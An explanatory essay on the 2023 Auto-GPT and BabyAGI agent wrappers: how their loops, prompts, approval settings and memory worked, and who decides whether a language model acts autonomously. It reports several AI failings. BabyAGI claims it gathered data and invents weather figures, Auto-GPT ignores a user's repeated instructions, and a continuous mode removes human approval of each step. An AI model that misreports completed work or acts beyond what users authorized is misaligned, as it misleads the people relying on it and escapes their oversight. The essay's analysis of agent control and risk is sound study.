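# AutoGPT, BabyAGI and the hobbyist AI agents of 2023: who decides whether a language model acts on its own

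## What happened in the spring of 2023

Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, two open-source programs, appeared within days of each other in the spring of 2023. Each sent text to a language model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4, in a loop and used the model's output to set the next task, so a person only had to set the goal at the start. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer in Edinburgh, wrote Auto-GPT, and Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, wrote BabyAGI. People soon called such programs "autonomous agents". They finished few of the jobs people gave them, but for some weeks they drew more attention than almost any other software. They also raised the question of who decides whether a language model acts on its own, because two people outside OpenAI had given its models a kind of independence that the company did not sell.

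### Models, wrappers and agents

A language model continues text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model that learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a document. OpenAI then adjusted the model using people's judgements of its answers. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-4*, explains that without this step the model might respond to a question with text far from what the user wanted. The text a person supplies is the prompt, and the model's continuation is the reply.

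GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, but it runs only when prompted and stops once its reply is complete. It has no clock or to-do list, and it cannot open a web page or save a file unless other software does so for it. It also keeps no record of earlier prompts and replies, so a prompt that depends on an earlier one has to include the earlier text. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat website, resends that text for its users, but it still waits for somebody to type. OpenAI listed among GPT-4's limitations that it does not learn from experience and has a limited context window, which is the amount of text it can take into account at once. For the standard version the limit was 8,192 tokens, or roughly a dozen pages.

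People can reach the model by typing into a website or through the API (application programming interface), a paid channel that lets an outside program send a prompt to OpenAI's computers and receive the reply. With every request, the program sends the customer's API key, a secret string of characters that lets OpenAI know whom to bill and cut a customer off if it chooses. OpenAI opened a waiting list for API access to GPT-4 and let developers in gradually. It charged 3 cents per thousand tokens of prompt and 6 cents per thousand tokens of reply, and by default allowed each customer 200 requests a minute.

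With a key, any programmer could write code that sent a prompt, read the reply and sent another prompt based on it. Ordinary code like this around a language model is called a wrapper (researchers also say "scaffold" or "harness"). A wrapper can store earlier replies and include them in later prompts, which gives the model a makeshift memory. It can also treat a reply as a command, for example by running a web search that the reply names and pasting the results into the next prompt. An agent is a language model in a wrapper that pursues a goal over many steps, with tools such as a web browser. Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*, one of the first explanations for general readers, explained that agents were appealing because most people lack the skill and patience to write prompt after prompt, and a loop could do it for them.

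### HustleGPT and the first Auto-GPT

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The next day Jackson Greathouse Fall, a graphic designer, announced on Twitter that he had given the model a budget of $100 and told it to make as much money as possible. He would act as its "human liaison" and buy whatever it told him to. According to *HustleGPT*, an entry in the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme, the model's replies proposed a shop for environmentally friendly gadgets, Fall set up the website, and by 19 March he had taken in more than $7,000, all from people who had seen the Twitter thread. Critics pointed out that the publicity had spoiled the experiment, but others still imitated it under the label "HustleGPT".

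In Fall's arrangement, the language model made the decisions, and a person carried out each instruction from the chat window and reported the result. The work was slow and much of it was mechanical, so a programmer would naturally think of automating the person's role.

Richards did so almost at once. On 16 March he announced "EntrepreneurGPT", an experiment to see whether GPT-4 could thrive in business if it had autonomy. Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT* reproduces the thread, in which he named two inspirations, Fall and the tests done for GPT-4's risk assessment before release, when OpenAI had brought in outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour. Richards kept his own role as small as he could, writing, "I will simply be its body." He would do only very simple tasks for the program and would refuse a command such as making a homepage for a website.

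Accounts of when Auto-GPT came out differ by two weeks. Know Your Meme counts the program of 16 March as the first version. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, wrote that Richards uploaded Auto-GPT to GitHub, the website where programmers share code, on 30 March. *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, a survey in Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, gives the same date. The two dates probably mark two stages of one project. Hardly anyone had noticed the program before 30 March, when Richards posted a demonstration of what was by then Auto-GPT.

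Auto-GPT drew attention on 2 April, when Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and co-founder of OpenAI, shared one of Richards's posts and called "AutoGPTs" the next frontier of prompt engineering, the craft of writing good prompts. A day later, Auto-GPT was the top trending project on GitHub. By the middle of the month, Kahn was using "AutoGPT" as the name of a whole category of software that included BabyAGI.

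Richards had studied game development at Edinburgh Napier University, graduating in 2020. According to AI Engineer's *Toran Bruce Richards*, he made a gravity simulation and a virtual-reality game, then ran a business that applied game technology to simulation and visualisation in other industries. He has given several reasons for the project. In the March 2023 thread, he described it as a business experiment. A few weeks later, he told the magazine Motherboard that he had wanted a program to email him the day's AI news, and had found that existing models struggled with tasks that needed long-term planning. In OpenUK's *A Fireside Chat* (2024), he said he believed that one round of next-word prediction was a fair imitation of a single "thought", and that ordinary programming techniques, especially those used in games, could chain such thoughts into a "mind".

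He also told OpenUK why he had made the code open source, meaning that anyone may read, copy and change it. He said the technology could improve the world or make it far worse depending on who had access, and that a large corporation would have kept it for itself and used it to automate expensive jobs. By then he was running a company built on the project, so hindsight may have influenced his explanation. The explanation also leaves out that Richards could give away only the wrapper. Everyone who ran it on GPT-4 still needed a key from OpenAI and paid OpenAI for each call.

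### BabyAGI and the copies

Nakajima was a partner at Untapped Capital, a small firm that invests in very young companies. He told Kahn that he was mainly an investor, not a software developer, and was surprised when other people began to run his code. On the project's GitHub page, *BabyAGI*, he asked for patience because he was new to GitHub and open source, ran his firm by day, and would look at proposed changes at night once his children were in bed. He was not new to programming, though. Every's *Building AI That Builds Itself* quotes him calling his coding projects an "incredibly fun hobby" that also helped his day job, since he wrote code about new technology instead of the blog posts other investors wrote.

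His idea came out of the HustleGPT trend, in which people used ChatGPT as a "co-founder" for business ideas and marketing copy. He told Kahn that he had watched them and wondered whether he could automate the whole process and have GPT-4 run a company by itself. He gave Fast Company Middle East a more modest account, saying he set out to automate part of his own work, such as research on companies and technologies, by copying his daily routine of doing the first task on his list, adding new tasks as they came up, and reordering the list at night. The accounts differ about his purpose but are compatible, since HustleGPT could have inspired the ambition while his routine shaped the design of BabyAGI, which is essentially a to-do list that renews itself.

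On 28 March Nakajima shared the result on Twitter as a "task-driven autonomous agent". A friend joked that it was a baby AGI, after artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual work a person can. The name stuck, although nobody involved thought the program was an AGI. Nakajima then realized that the program could pursue goals other than starting companies. He cut it to 105 lines of code and put it on GitHub. Latent Space dates that release to 2 April. A notice that Nakajima later added to the project, which Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI* reproduces, refers to "the original BabyAGI from March 2023", presumably counting from the Twitter post.

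Auto-GPT was much larger than BabyAGI and could do more. It had about 7,300 lines of code when Latent Space described it, and it could browse the web, start other agents and send tweets. Nakajima's first version of BabyAGI did nothing beyond writing tasks, writing answers to them and writing more tasks. Other developers, including the team behind LangChain, a popular toolkit for linking prompts together, soon made versions that acted on the internet.

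On 5 April an anonymous user posted a video of "ChaosGPT", an Auto-GPT run with the goal of destroying humanity. Know Your Meme's *ChaosGPT* describes its attempts as mostly unsuccessful. The same month three friends from Vancouver launched AgentGPT, which its first release notes (NewReleases, *github reworkd/AgentGPT v.0.1.0-beta*) describe as an attempt at AutoGPT "directly in the browser". Auto-GPT and BabyAGI both ran in a terminal, the text-only window where programmers type commands, and this kept most people from using them. With AgentGPT, they could open a web page and type a goal. Two of the founders told Chakrabarti, in *AgentGPT*, that they had been building a tool to help engineers fix faulty software and changed course when they saw the other two projects become popular. They credited their success more to being early and easy to use than to any technical advance. The first version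 had neither web browsing nor long-term memory; both were still planned.

### Who decided that GPT-4 would act?

Neither Richards nor Nakajima trained a model, and OpenAI had no part in either project beyond selling access to its models. Latent Space noted that the programs contained no new machine learning. Their ways of prompting also had precedents in research. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions, such as looking something up on Wikipedia, and read the result of each action before its next step. The paper also reported that the model sometimes repeated the same thoughts and actions and could not break out of the loop. *Reflexion* (2023) had a model write comments on its failed attempts and keep them in memory for the next try, and HuggingGPT, from the same spring, used one model to assign tasks to others. *Reflexion* and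 HuggingGPT appeared so close in time to Auto-GPT and BabyAGI that they look more like parallel efforts than sources.

A few hundred or a few thousand lines of ordinary code could turn a chatbot that waited for the user's next message into an agent that kept working. Richards wrote Auto-GPT to ask for the user's approval before each step, but he also included a setting, continuous mode, that removed this requirement. Each user chose whether to switch it on. OpenAI made none of these choices, but it had trained the model that the agents relied on, and it decided who received an API key. Many people had no API access to GPT-4 that April. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, joked in *On AutoGPT* about "us clowns without proper access", who had to run the program on the older and weaker GPT-3.5.

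The episode can be read as showing that wrapper authors decide whether a language model acts on its own, that model developers do, or that neither can decide it alone. The argument for wrapper authors is that if an investor can, as a hobby, turn a chatbot into an agent with 105 lines of code, a company's decision to sell only a chatbot does little to prevent agents, and control lies with people who did not train the model. The argument for model developers is that their training fixes what a model can do and what it will refuse, and that they can raise the price or withdraw access. Mowshowitz was more concerned with timing. He worried about an "agent overhang", meaning abilities in existing models that nobody had yet turned into agents and that somebody might release all at once. On that view, it was better for hobbyists to build weak agents early and in public.

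Which view is right depends on four disputed questions of fact. The most basic is why the agents failed, since amateurs could fix a fault in the wrapper but only the developer could fix one in the model. The second is how much useful work or damage resulted from the programs' popularity. The third is whether OpenAI and its competitors tried to stop the hobbyists, ignored them or took over their idea. The last concerns 2026, when hobbyists again put wrappers around companies' models, which were by then far stronger.

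## How the programs worked, step by step

Auto-GPT required every reply from the model to contain a command, which its code then carried out, while BabyAGI's code mainly managed the task list. In both programs, any independence the model had came from the wording of the prompts and a few rules for handling its replies.

### One cycle of Auto-GPT

A session began with questions in the terminal. In one that doutv recorded in *Explain Auto-GPT*, using version 0.2.1, the program prompted the user for a name for the AI, a role and up to five goals. SiliconANGLE (2023) described an example named "RestaurantMappingApp-GPT", whose role was to develop a web app with maps of nearby restaurants and whose goals included writing the back end in Python. If the user typed nothing, the program used Richards's default, an AI for running businesses named Entrepreneur-GPT, with the goals of increasing its net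 worth, growing a Twitter account and managing several businesses. The program saved the answers in a file for later sessions.

The program built a much longer prompt from these few lines. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (Tebbs, 2023) reproduces the full text that one copy sent on 18 April 2023. It begins with the name and role, and an instruction to make all decisions independently and pursue simple strategies "with no legal complications". The goals follow, and then four constraints. One puts the model's short-term memory at about 4,000 words and advises it to save important information to files immediately. The prompt then lists 19 commands and a set of resources, and gives advice on self-evaluation, including a reminder that every command has a cost. It ends with the required reply format, the date and time, any recalled memories, and an instruction to choose the next command.

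With these commands the model could search Google, read web pages, write and delete files, run Python programs and shell commands (instructions to the computer's operating system), generate images, and start other GPT agents and message them. It could also do nothing, or declare the task complete, which shut the program down.

The model had to answer in JSON, a text format with labelled fields that code can read. The shortened reply below comes from a run that a user logged in April 2023 on Weights & Biases, a service for recording machine-learning experiments.

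```
{
  "thoughts": {
    "text": "I need to find the weather in Dublin and San Francisco.",
    "reasoning": "...",
    "plan": "- Google the weather in Dublin ... - Shut down",
    "criticism": "None",
    "speak": "..."
  },
  "command": {
    "name": "google",
    "args": { "input": "current weather in Dublin" }
  }
}
```

The program acted only on the part labelled "command". The "thoughts" let the user follow along (in speech mode the program read out the "speak" line), and, as Tebbs noted, they became input for later steps. They could also affect the command, because a language model writes its reply in order and the "reasoning" and "plan" came first. An early draft of Richards's prompt put the command first, so the reasoning could not influence it. Grootendorst, in *Decoding Auto-GPT*, traced the later order to the ReAct method. Chen's *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, an investor's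 reading, for Sequoia, of the code, also described a second call to the model to assess whether the proposed action was good or bad and why.

The thoughts and the command did not always match. In another run in the Weights & Biases log, the user wanted code that would search for flights on the website Skyscanner. The model wrote in its "speak" line that it would now provide the code, but its command was to do nothing, and the program reported that it had performed no action. Some steps later, the model's plan was to ask the user to review the code. The list had no command for asking the user, so the model used the one for reading a file, and the program sent back the code the model had just written.

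When a reply arrived, the program displayed it and waited for the user's approval. It then ran the code for the command, added the result to the conversation history, and sent the model a new prompt with the history attached. A few commands needed further calls to a model. To get information from a web page, the main model supplied an address and a question. The program opened the page in a browser, used another model call to answer the question from the page's text, and gave the main model only that answer and a handful of links. This kept long pages from filling the context window, but it meant that the main model never read the page.

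### A weather question in twelve steps

In the run that produced the reply above, the user named the AI "Weather-Master" and gave it four goals: find the current weather in Dublin, find it in San Francisco, calculate the difference, and shut down. The log contains twelve replies from the model.

| Step | Command | What the model got back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search Google for Dublin's weather | Eight search results |
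| 2 | Browse AccuWeather's Dublin page | Mostly cloudy, 12°C |
| 3 | Search Google for San Francisco's weather | Eight search results |
| 4 | Browse AccuWeather's San Francisco page | Cloudy, 9°C |
| 5 | "Evaluate" four lines of code that subtract 9 from 12 | Advice to use clearer variable names and add comments |
| 6 | Evaluate the code with longer variable names | The same advice |
| 7 | Evaluate the code with comments added | An error, because the program could not read the reply as JSON |
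| 8 | Evaluate the same code, with the format corrected | Advice on comments, names and functions |
| 9 | Evaluate the same code | A message from the user that the code looked fine and the model should run it |
| 10 | Evaluate the same code | More advice on comments, names and functions |
| 11 | Evaluate the same code | A second message from the user to run the code |
| 12 | Evaluate the same code | The log ends |

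The first four steps went well. The model searched, picked a suitable page, extracted a temperature and moved on to the next city, removing each item from its plan as it finished. By the end of step 4 it had both temperatures, and a person reading along could see that the answer was three degrees.

At step 5 the model chose a command called evaluate_code. The command only returned suggestions for improving code, although its name implies that it runs code. The model revised the code in response to the suggestions and submitted it again. It could have saved the code to a file and used another listed command to run the file, but it never tried this, even after the user had twice told it to run the code. It also didn't simply state the answer. The developers later renamed the command analyze_code. The misleading name was a fault in the wrapper, although a stronger model might have noticed the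 problem after the second round of suggestions.

### What the steps cost

Because the model keeps nothing between calls, Auto-GPT had to send the goals, the command list and the history again at every step, and the user paid for all of it each time. sudoapps, in *Technical Dive into AutoGPT*, found that the program passed along the full conversation up to the token limit. Take a step with 4,000 tokens of prompt and 500 tokens of reply. At GPT-4's 2023 prices of 3 and 6 cents per thousand, it cost:

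```
4 × $0.03  +  0.5 × $0.06  =  $0.12 + $0.03  =  $0.15
50 steps:     50 × $0.15   =  $7.50
```

Four-fifths of that cost was for the prompt, most of which repeated text from earlier steps. The cost per step also rose as the history grew. With a 7,500-token prompt, close to the most that standard GPT-4 could accept while leaving room for a reply, a step cost about 25 cents and fifty steps cost $12.75. These figures exclude the extra calls for summarising web pages and storing memories.

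At 15 cents a step, the weather run would have cost $1.80, including $1.20 for the eight attempts to subtract 9 from 12. These sums are small for a business, but a program that took a step every half-minute would have cost $18 an hour, whether it was making progress or stuck. Auto-GPT's README, the introductory page that came with the code, described the program as "quite expensive to run".

### The vector database as memory

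In a survey of language-model agents, Weng (2023) compared the context window to human short-term memory and an outside store of text to long-term memory. In Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, that store was usually a vector database, which finds text by meaning instead of by exact words.

It relies on a separate model that turns any piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length. In a version of BabyAGI that LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* sets out, the list has 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a note that Dublin is cloudy at 12°C lies close to the query "weather in Ireland", although the two share no words. To search the database, the program computes the embedding *q* of the query and compares it with the embedding *e* of each stored text. A common measure of closeness is the inner product:

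```
q · e  =  q₁e₁ + q₂e₂ + ... + qₙeₙ
```

The program returns the few texts with the highest values. LangChain's version instead ranks texts by the straight-line distance between the lists. If every list is a vector of length 1, the two methods give the same ranking, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2(*q* · *e*).

*Revolutionizing Autonomous AI*, an article by Zilliz, which sells vector databases, describes how Auto-GPT's memory worked. After each step, the program automatically stored the command and its result with their embedding. Before the next step, it searched the store using recent messages as the query and copied the best matches into the prompt, under the line "This reminds you of these events from your past". The model could then use information from steps that had already dropped out of its context window. In Richards's early draft, the model had to manage the memory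 itself, with commands for adding, overwriting and deleting entries.

It is doubtful that the database contributed much. By default, Auto-GPT kept its memories in an ordinary file on the user's computer, though users could choose services such as Pinecone, Milvus and Weaviate instead. Chen thought a plain file worked fine, and Latent Space questioned why people were using Pinecone to store about ten things. A run of fifty steps leaves about fifty entries, and a laptop can compare a query with all of them in an instant. The search methods Weng describes, which give up a little accuracy for a large gain in speed, matter for much bigger collections.

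By default, the long-term memory did not last from one run to the next. According to the README for version 0.2.2, the program wiped it at the start of every run unless the user had chosen the Redis database and turned the wiping off. A user could load documents into the memory for the model to draw on. Within a run, the model could also write notes to files, as the prompt advised, and in doutv's session it proposed saving its search results for this reason. Grootendorst describes a version that used a running summary of past actions, which at the start of a run contained only the words "I was created".

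### BabyAGI's loop

BabyAGI needed far less machinery. The user gave it an objective and a first task, and the program then repeated four operations: do the first task, store the result, create new tasks and reorder the list. In LangChain's version, the loop runs like this:

```
objective = the user's goal
tasks     = ["Make a todo list"]

repeat:
    task    = remove the first item from tasks
    context = names of up to 5 stored tasks, nearest to the objective
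    result  = MODEL: do this task         (objective, context, task)
    store the result in the vector database with the task's name
    new     = MODEL: create new tasks     (objective, task, result, tasks)
    tasks   = tasks + new
    tasks   = MODEL: reorder these tasks  (objective, tasks)
```

Each round therefore takes three calls to the model. Nakajima called the three parts the execution, task creation and prioritization agents, but they are the same model with different instructions. Belcic and Stryker write in *What is BabyAGI?*, an explainer for IBM, that the prioritization agent works out which tasks depend on others. But the prompt in LangChain's version only instructs the model to tidy the formatting, reorder the tasks with the objective in mind, and remove none.

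The memory was also oddly limited. According to Nakajima's README, the program stores and retrieves the results of tasks. LangChain's code stores the results but puts only the names of earlier tasks into the next execution prompt. After the model gathered temperature data, the next prompt included the name of that task but not the data. A result could influence later work only through the new tasks that the model wrote in response to it.

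In a sample run, LangChain gave BabyAGI the objective of writing a weather report for San Francisco. In the first round, the model wrote a to-do list. In the second, it wrote that it had gathered data and that the day's temperature would range from 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. In the third, it gave the current temperature as about 65 degrees with clear skies, and a different range for the day, 60 to 70. The program had no access to weather data, so the model had made up all these figures, and LangChain's guide accordingly describes BabyAGI as an agent that can "pretend to execute tasks". The to-do list had five tasks waiting after the first round and nine after the second, and the run ended after the third only because LangChain had set a limit.

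The original program also only wrote text and had the same weakness, though this mattered less for some objectives. In *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer posted output from a modified BabyAGI running on GPT-4. Its objective was to become a machine-learning expert, and its first task was to learn about tensors (arrays of numbers). The model wrote that it had already learned about tensors, produced a competent summary, and listed seven further topics. It had learned nothing, but the text might have been useful to a student.

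Tools could fill part of the gap. *BabyAGI*, a page of LangChain's documentation, first runs the plain loop, which it says gives no "concrete results", and then runs it again with a web search. The second run returned wind speeds and forecasts in the style of a weather service. The next task was to create a graph, but the model had no tool for drawing one. It replied with a sentence describing the graph, and in the following round it referred the reader to "the graph created".

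### Who set the degree of autonomy

How far Auto-GPT acted on its own depended on several separate settings, and different people held them.

| Setting | Effect | Who held it |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step approval (the default) | The program ran no command until the user agreed | Richards wrote the default, and the user decided on each command |
| Approval for N steps | The program ran the next N commands without asking | The user, at any point in a run |
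| Continuous mode | The program never asked | Richards built it, and the user switched it on |
| Command list | Fixed what the model could do at all | Richards and other contributors, with some options for the user |
| Spending limit | Capped what the program could cost | The user set it in an OpenAI account, and OpenAI enforced it |

The approval prompt came up after every reply. The user could type "y" to run the command, "y -N" (with a number for N) to run that many in a row, or "n" to quit. The program treated anything else as feedback, so it skipped the command and sent the user's words to the model, as in steps 9 and 11 of the weather run. The model's own prompt listed "No user assistance" among the constraints, although by default a person checked every command.

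Users turned on continuous mode by adding one word to the command that started the program. The README advised against using it and warned that the AI might run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". Users could stop the program by pressing Ctrl+C. Latent Space thought that both this mode and the limited version were very likely to go wrong and needed close watching, which removes much of the benefit of not having to approve each step. AutoGPT's documentation for the old program still includes the mode, with the same warning.

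The command list mattered as much as the approval step, since a model that can only search and take notes can do little harm even unsupervised. Richards and his contributors gave the model many more commands than that. A somewhat later version of the code included shell commands and file downloads only if the user enabled them in the settings. Users could also add commands through plugins, small programs by other developers. The README included a warning to review a plugin's code first, because a plugin could do anything, including steal the user's API keys. According to Chen, the number of approved plugins rose from two to almost twenty within two weeks.

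BabyAGI had no approval step and ran until the user stopped it. Nakajima asked people to use it responsibly because running it continuously could lead to high API usage. As long as it only wrote text, the main risk was a large bill. With tools attached, the same loop would have had more freedom than Auto-GPT in its default mode.

Only the spending limit lay outside the user's computer, and OpenAI could enforce it because every step went through its API. The rest was open-source code that anybody with some knowledge of Python could edit, so a user could remove Richards's default of asking first. The README urged users to set a spending limit and monitor it. Its disclaimer made them solely responsible for what they did with the program's output, and by running the program they agreed to cover the developers' legal costs if their use led to a claim.

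## The view that whoever writes the wrapper decides

Richards made Auto-GPT ask for approval before each step, but users could turn that setting off. In April 2023, several writers on AI risk concluded more generally that the people who wrote and ran wrappers would decide whether language models acted on their own, whatever the companies that trained the models chose to sell.

### The case as its holders made it

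Mowshowitz described a "Plan A" for safe AI, in which AI systems answer questions and pursue no goals. People could ask such a system how to build safe fusion power plants, and it would give its best answer and stop. He was unsure whether this was technically possible. Even if it was, he wrote in *On AutoGPT*, the plan "only can work if we don't intentionally turn them into agents" by wrapping code around them. He added that people had already failed to show that restraint.

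Mowshowitz expected the financial incentive to keep people trying to build real agents, because a working one would be enormously valuable to whoever had it. He was confident that the writer Sarah Constantin was wrong to call that incentive fairly weak. He also thought that however foolish an instruction was, somebody would give it to an agent almost at once, out of mischief. A commenter on the forum copy of *On AutoGPT* reported that people in the project's voice chat tried out the program around the clock, and that their most common test was "make paperclips", a joke about a thought experiment in which an AI with that goal destroys the world.

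Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), went further the same month in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*. "Anyone can spawn a dumb AGI", he wrote, and could have it run their social media or try to destroy humanity. He had long expected people to make language models prompt themselves, but was surprised by how easy it was. He estimated that BabyAGI had taken about three days to build, with GPT-4 writing the code. He predicted that there would be many agents under many owners, some good and some bad, and that the agents would improve with every new model and every better wrapper. He thought attack was easier than defence, so he concluded that the world would eventually need very strong global monitoring, including breaking all encryption. He wrote the post in a hurry and warned that he was unsure of its predictions.

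The Center for AI Safety took a calmer view of the agents in its *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, published on 18 April. It said they were in their infancy, planned badly over long periods and repeated their own mistakes. The center was more worried about how many people could start one, because if someone ever builds an AI that can do severe harm, only one person has to ask it to.

### From cheap code to many agents

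These writers share an argument with four premises:

1. A wrapper costs very little to write.
2. Its author needs nobody's permission.
3. Once the author publishes the code, anyone can copy and change it.
4. If one person holds back, everybody else remains free to go ahead.

If all four are true, no single person or company can keep a widely available model from running as an agent.

The claim that a wrapper takes little work to write is the easiest to confirm, since Nakajima's program had 105 lines. That December, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) made the point in a more scholarly way, surveying methods for getting more out of a finished model. One of its examples is a wrapper called LATS, which has a model try several solutions to a problem, test them and build on the best. On a set of programming problems, GPT-3.5 inside LATS did better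 than GPT-4 with ordinary prompting, although GPT-4 had taken an estimated ten times as much computation to train. A good wrapper could therefore sometimes make up for a weaker model, though LATS used about 80 times as much computation on each problem. The paper concluded that such improvements would be hard to govern because a wide range of people could make them.

Wrapper authors had less control than the paper's results suggest, because several of the largest gains came from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. WebGPT, for instance, was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on records of people using a web browser. The extra training took only about 0.01% of the original computation, but it required access to the model itself. Richards and Nakajima had no such access to GPT-4, and in July 2023 OpenAI was still working on a way to let customers fine-tune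 it. Wrapper authors could change the prompts, the tools and the order of the steps, but not the model.

Permission is also a mixed case, because OpenAI at first limited API access to GPT-4. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-4 API general availability*, dated 6 July 2023, opened access to existing customers with a record of successful payments, an easy condition to meet, and promised access to new customers by the end of the month. Wrapper authors could also prepare to change suppliers. LangChain advertised its version of BabyAGI partly by saying that users could easily swap OpenAI's model for another. In April 2023 the investor Nathan Benaich told Kahn that agents might one day run on free, open models as capable as GPT-4 was then. A user running such a model on their own computer would not need an API key.

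The argument is strongest on copying. Richards released Auto-GPT under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse and alter the code. By May 2025, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, GitHub users had made about 2,800 copies of BabyAGI under their own accounts. Many of these copies probably sat unused, but they would have survived if Nakajima had deleted the original. After reading *On AutoGPT*, one programmer wrote a "kill switch" for Auto-GPT and offered it to the project. Even if Richards had accepted it, the licence would have let any user remove it from their own copy. Wrappers also change quickly. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* (2026) points out that new versions of a model come months apart, while Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes has several releases in one day. A developer that relied on retraining its model to discourage some kind of wrapper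 would always be behind the latest wrappers.

There is good evidence that one person's restraint would have changed little in 2023. If Richards had kept Auto-GPT to himself, BabyAGI would still have appeared within days. Well-funded companies were also working towards similar products. Kahn named Adept AI, which had raised $415 million, and Inflection AI, which had raised $225 million.

It is less clear that people would have ignored a request to hold back. One commenter on *On AutoGPT* called Mowshowitz's inference from Auto-GPT to human nature "really bad reasoning". The only evidence that people would not hold back was Auto-GPT itself, and hardly anyone had asked them to. People concerned with AI safety had objected weakly, and those working on policy did not seem to be calling for a ban. The commenter was right that nobody had run the check Mowshowitz joked about.

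Such requests have sometimes worked. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. But the microbiologists belonged to one profession, and their experiments needed laboratories. Anyone with a laptop and an API key could run Auto-GPT, and no association could speak for all of them. With so many people involved, Mowshowitz's pessimism is reasonable even though his evidence was thin.

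### The arithmetic of many actors

The Center for AI Safety linked its warning to the "unilateralist's curse", an idea from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose that *N* people could each take some step, and that each has the same small probability *p* of taking it. One person refrains with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The probability that at least one person acts is therefore:

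```
P  =  1 − (1 − p)^N
```

With *p* = 0.001, so that each person has one chance in a thousand of acting, the results are:

| Number of people or companies able to act | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

If only five companies could build agents, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, their caution would probably be enough to prevent it. At the same odds, about ten out of 10,000 people with API keys would build one. Ten thousand is a low figure for 2023, since OpenAI reported in July that millions of developers had asked for GPT-4 access. With a million key holders, each person's probability would have to be about one in a hundred million to keep the chance of even one agent below 1%.

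This calculation holds even if nobody is reckless or malicious. In the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, everyone wants to do good, but each person estimates the value of the step with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1, on a scale where the typical error is 1, about 16% of people will wrongly judge the step worthwhile, and with only four people the chance that somebody takes it is about half. A one-in-a-thousand chance of each person acting corresponds to a true value of about −3.1, a step that almost everybody would recognise as bad.

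The newsletter applied the same formula to someone who wants to do harm, but the original remedies would not work on such a person. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who know many others could act should demand stronger evidence before acting, or defer to what a majority would choose. In one version of their model, each of four people should act only if the estimated value is above 1, instead of above 0. A conscientious programmer might follow such a rule, but somebody who sets up an agent to cause trouble or make an entertaining video would ignore it.

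The calculation assumes that people decide independently. Suppose instead that a shared restraint, such as a law or a strong professional norm, has a 50% chance of stopping everybody, and that otherwise each person acts with probability 0.002. Each person's overall probability of acting is still 0.001, but the chance that at least one of 10,000 people acts falls from over 99.99% to about 50%. A company that can cut off all its customers at once has a similar effect.

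Richards, Nakajima and the founders of AgentGPT were all following somebody else's example, so the hobbyists of 2023 did not decide independently. Such imitation leads to more agents after the first one, though it does not make the first one more likely.

The formula also leaves out differences in willingness and ability. Differences in willingness hardly change the conclusion. If the average probability stays the same and people still decide independently, a mix of eager and reluctant people makes it slightly more likely that somebody acts. Differences in ability matter more, because people who cannot get the program running do not count toward *N*.

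A high chance that somebody acts is bad only if the action is harmful. If the action is worthwhile, it helps that many people can take it, because a few overcautious ones cannot block it. Bostrom and colleagues admit that the historical record may favour people who acted alone. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access presumably would not have. But they suggest that people may remember the successes better. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, emphasises their admission about history. Richards could defend publishing Auto-GPT on similar grounds, since he said he did it to keep the technology out of the sole control of a large corporation.

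### Starting an agent and having one that works

All of this supports the claim that somebody will run an agent. Herd and the Center for AI Safety were worried that agents would be capable or harmful, which is a much stronger claim. A user who starts a loop cannot ensure that it succeeds. The weather run, for instance, got stuck on a subtraction. Mowshowitz acknowledged this. Asked what Auto-GPT had accomplished, he answered "Nothing, absolutely nothing", then allowed that it had done some market research. The favourable reports he had seen were mostly about things that GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing could do without it.

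The formula can take account of this. Let *a* be the probability that a person starts an agent for some demanding purpose and *s* the probability that such an agent succeeds:

```
P  =  1 − (1 − a × s)^N
```

With *a* = 0.001 and 10,000 people, somebody almost certainly starts an agent. If one agent in 10,000 succeeds, the chance that anybody has a successful one is only about 0.1%. If the model cannot do the task, *s* is zero, and adding more users does not raise that chance.

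The wrappers' results were also far from independent. Every wrapper around GPT-4 inherited the same weaknesses, so thousands of failures could have one cause. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reports that Kinniment and colleagues tested four agent designs in 2023 on tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help. The agents could generally manage the easiest tasks, such as searching files for a password, but none managed the harder ones, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet. Four designs are too few to prove that no wrapper could have succeeded, but their shared failure is consistent with a limit in the models.

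Defenders of the view can reply that the failure was temporary. Mowshowitz expected better memory, focus and tools to improve the agents a good deal even without better models, and he expected the next generation of models to make them much more robust. Because the wrappers were already available, everyone with an API key would have a stronger agent on the day a stronger model was released. This reply is fair, but it gives up part of the original claim. Users would still decide whether to run a model as an agent, but the company that trained it would largely decide when doing so became worthwhile.

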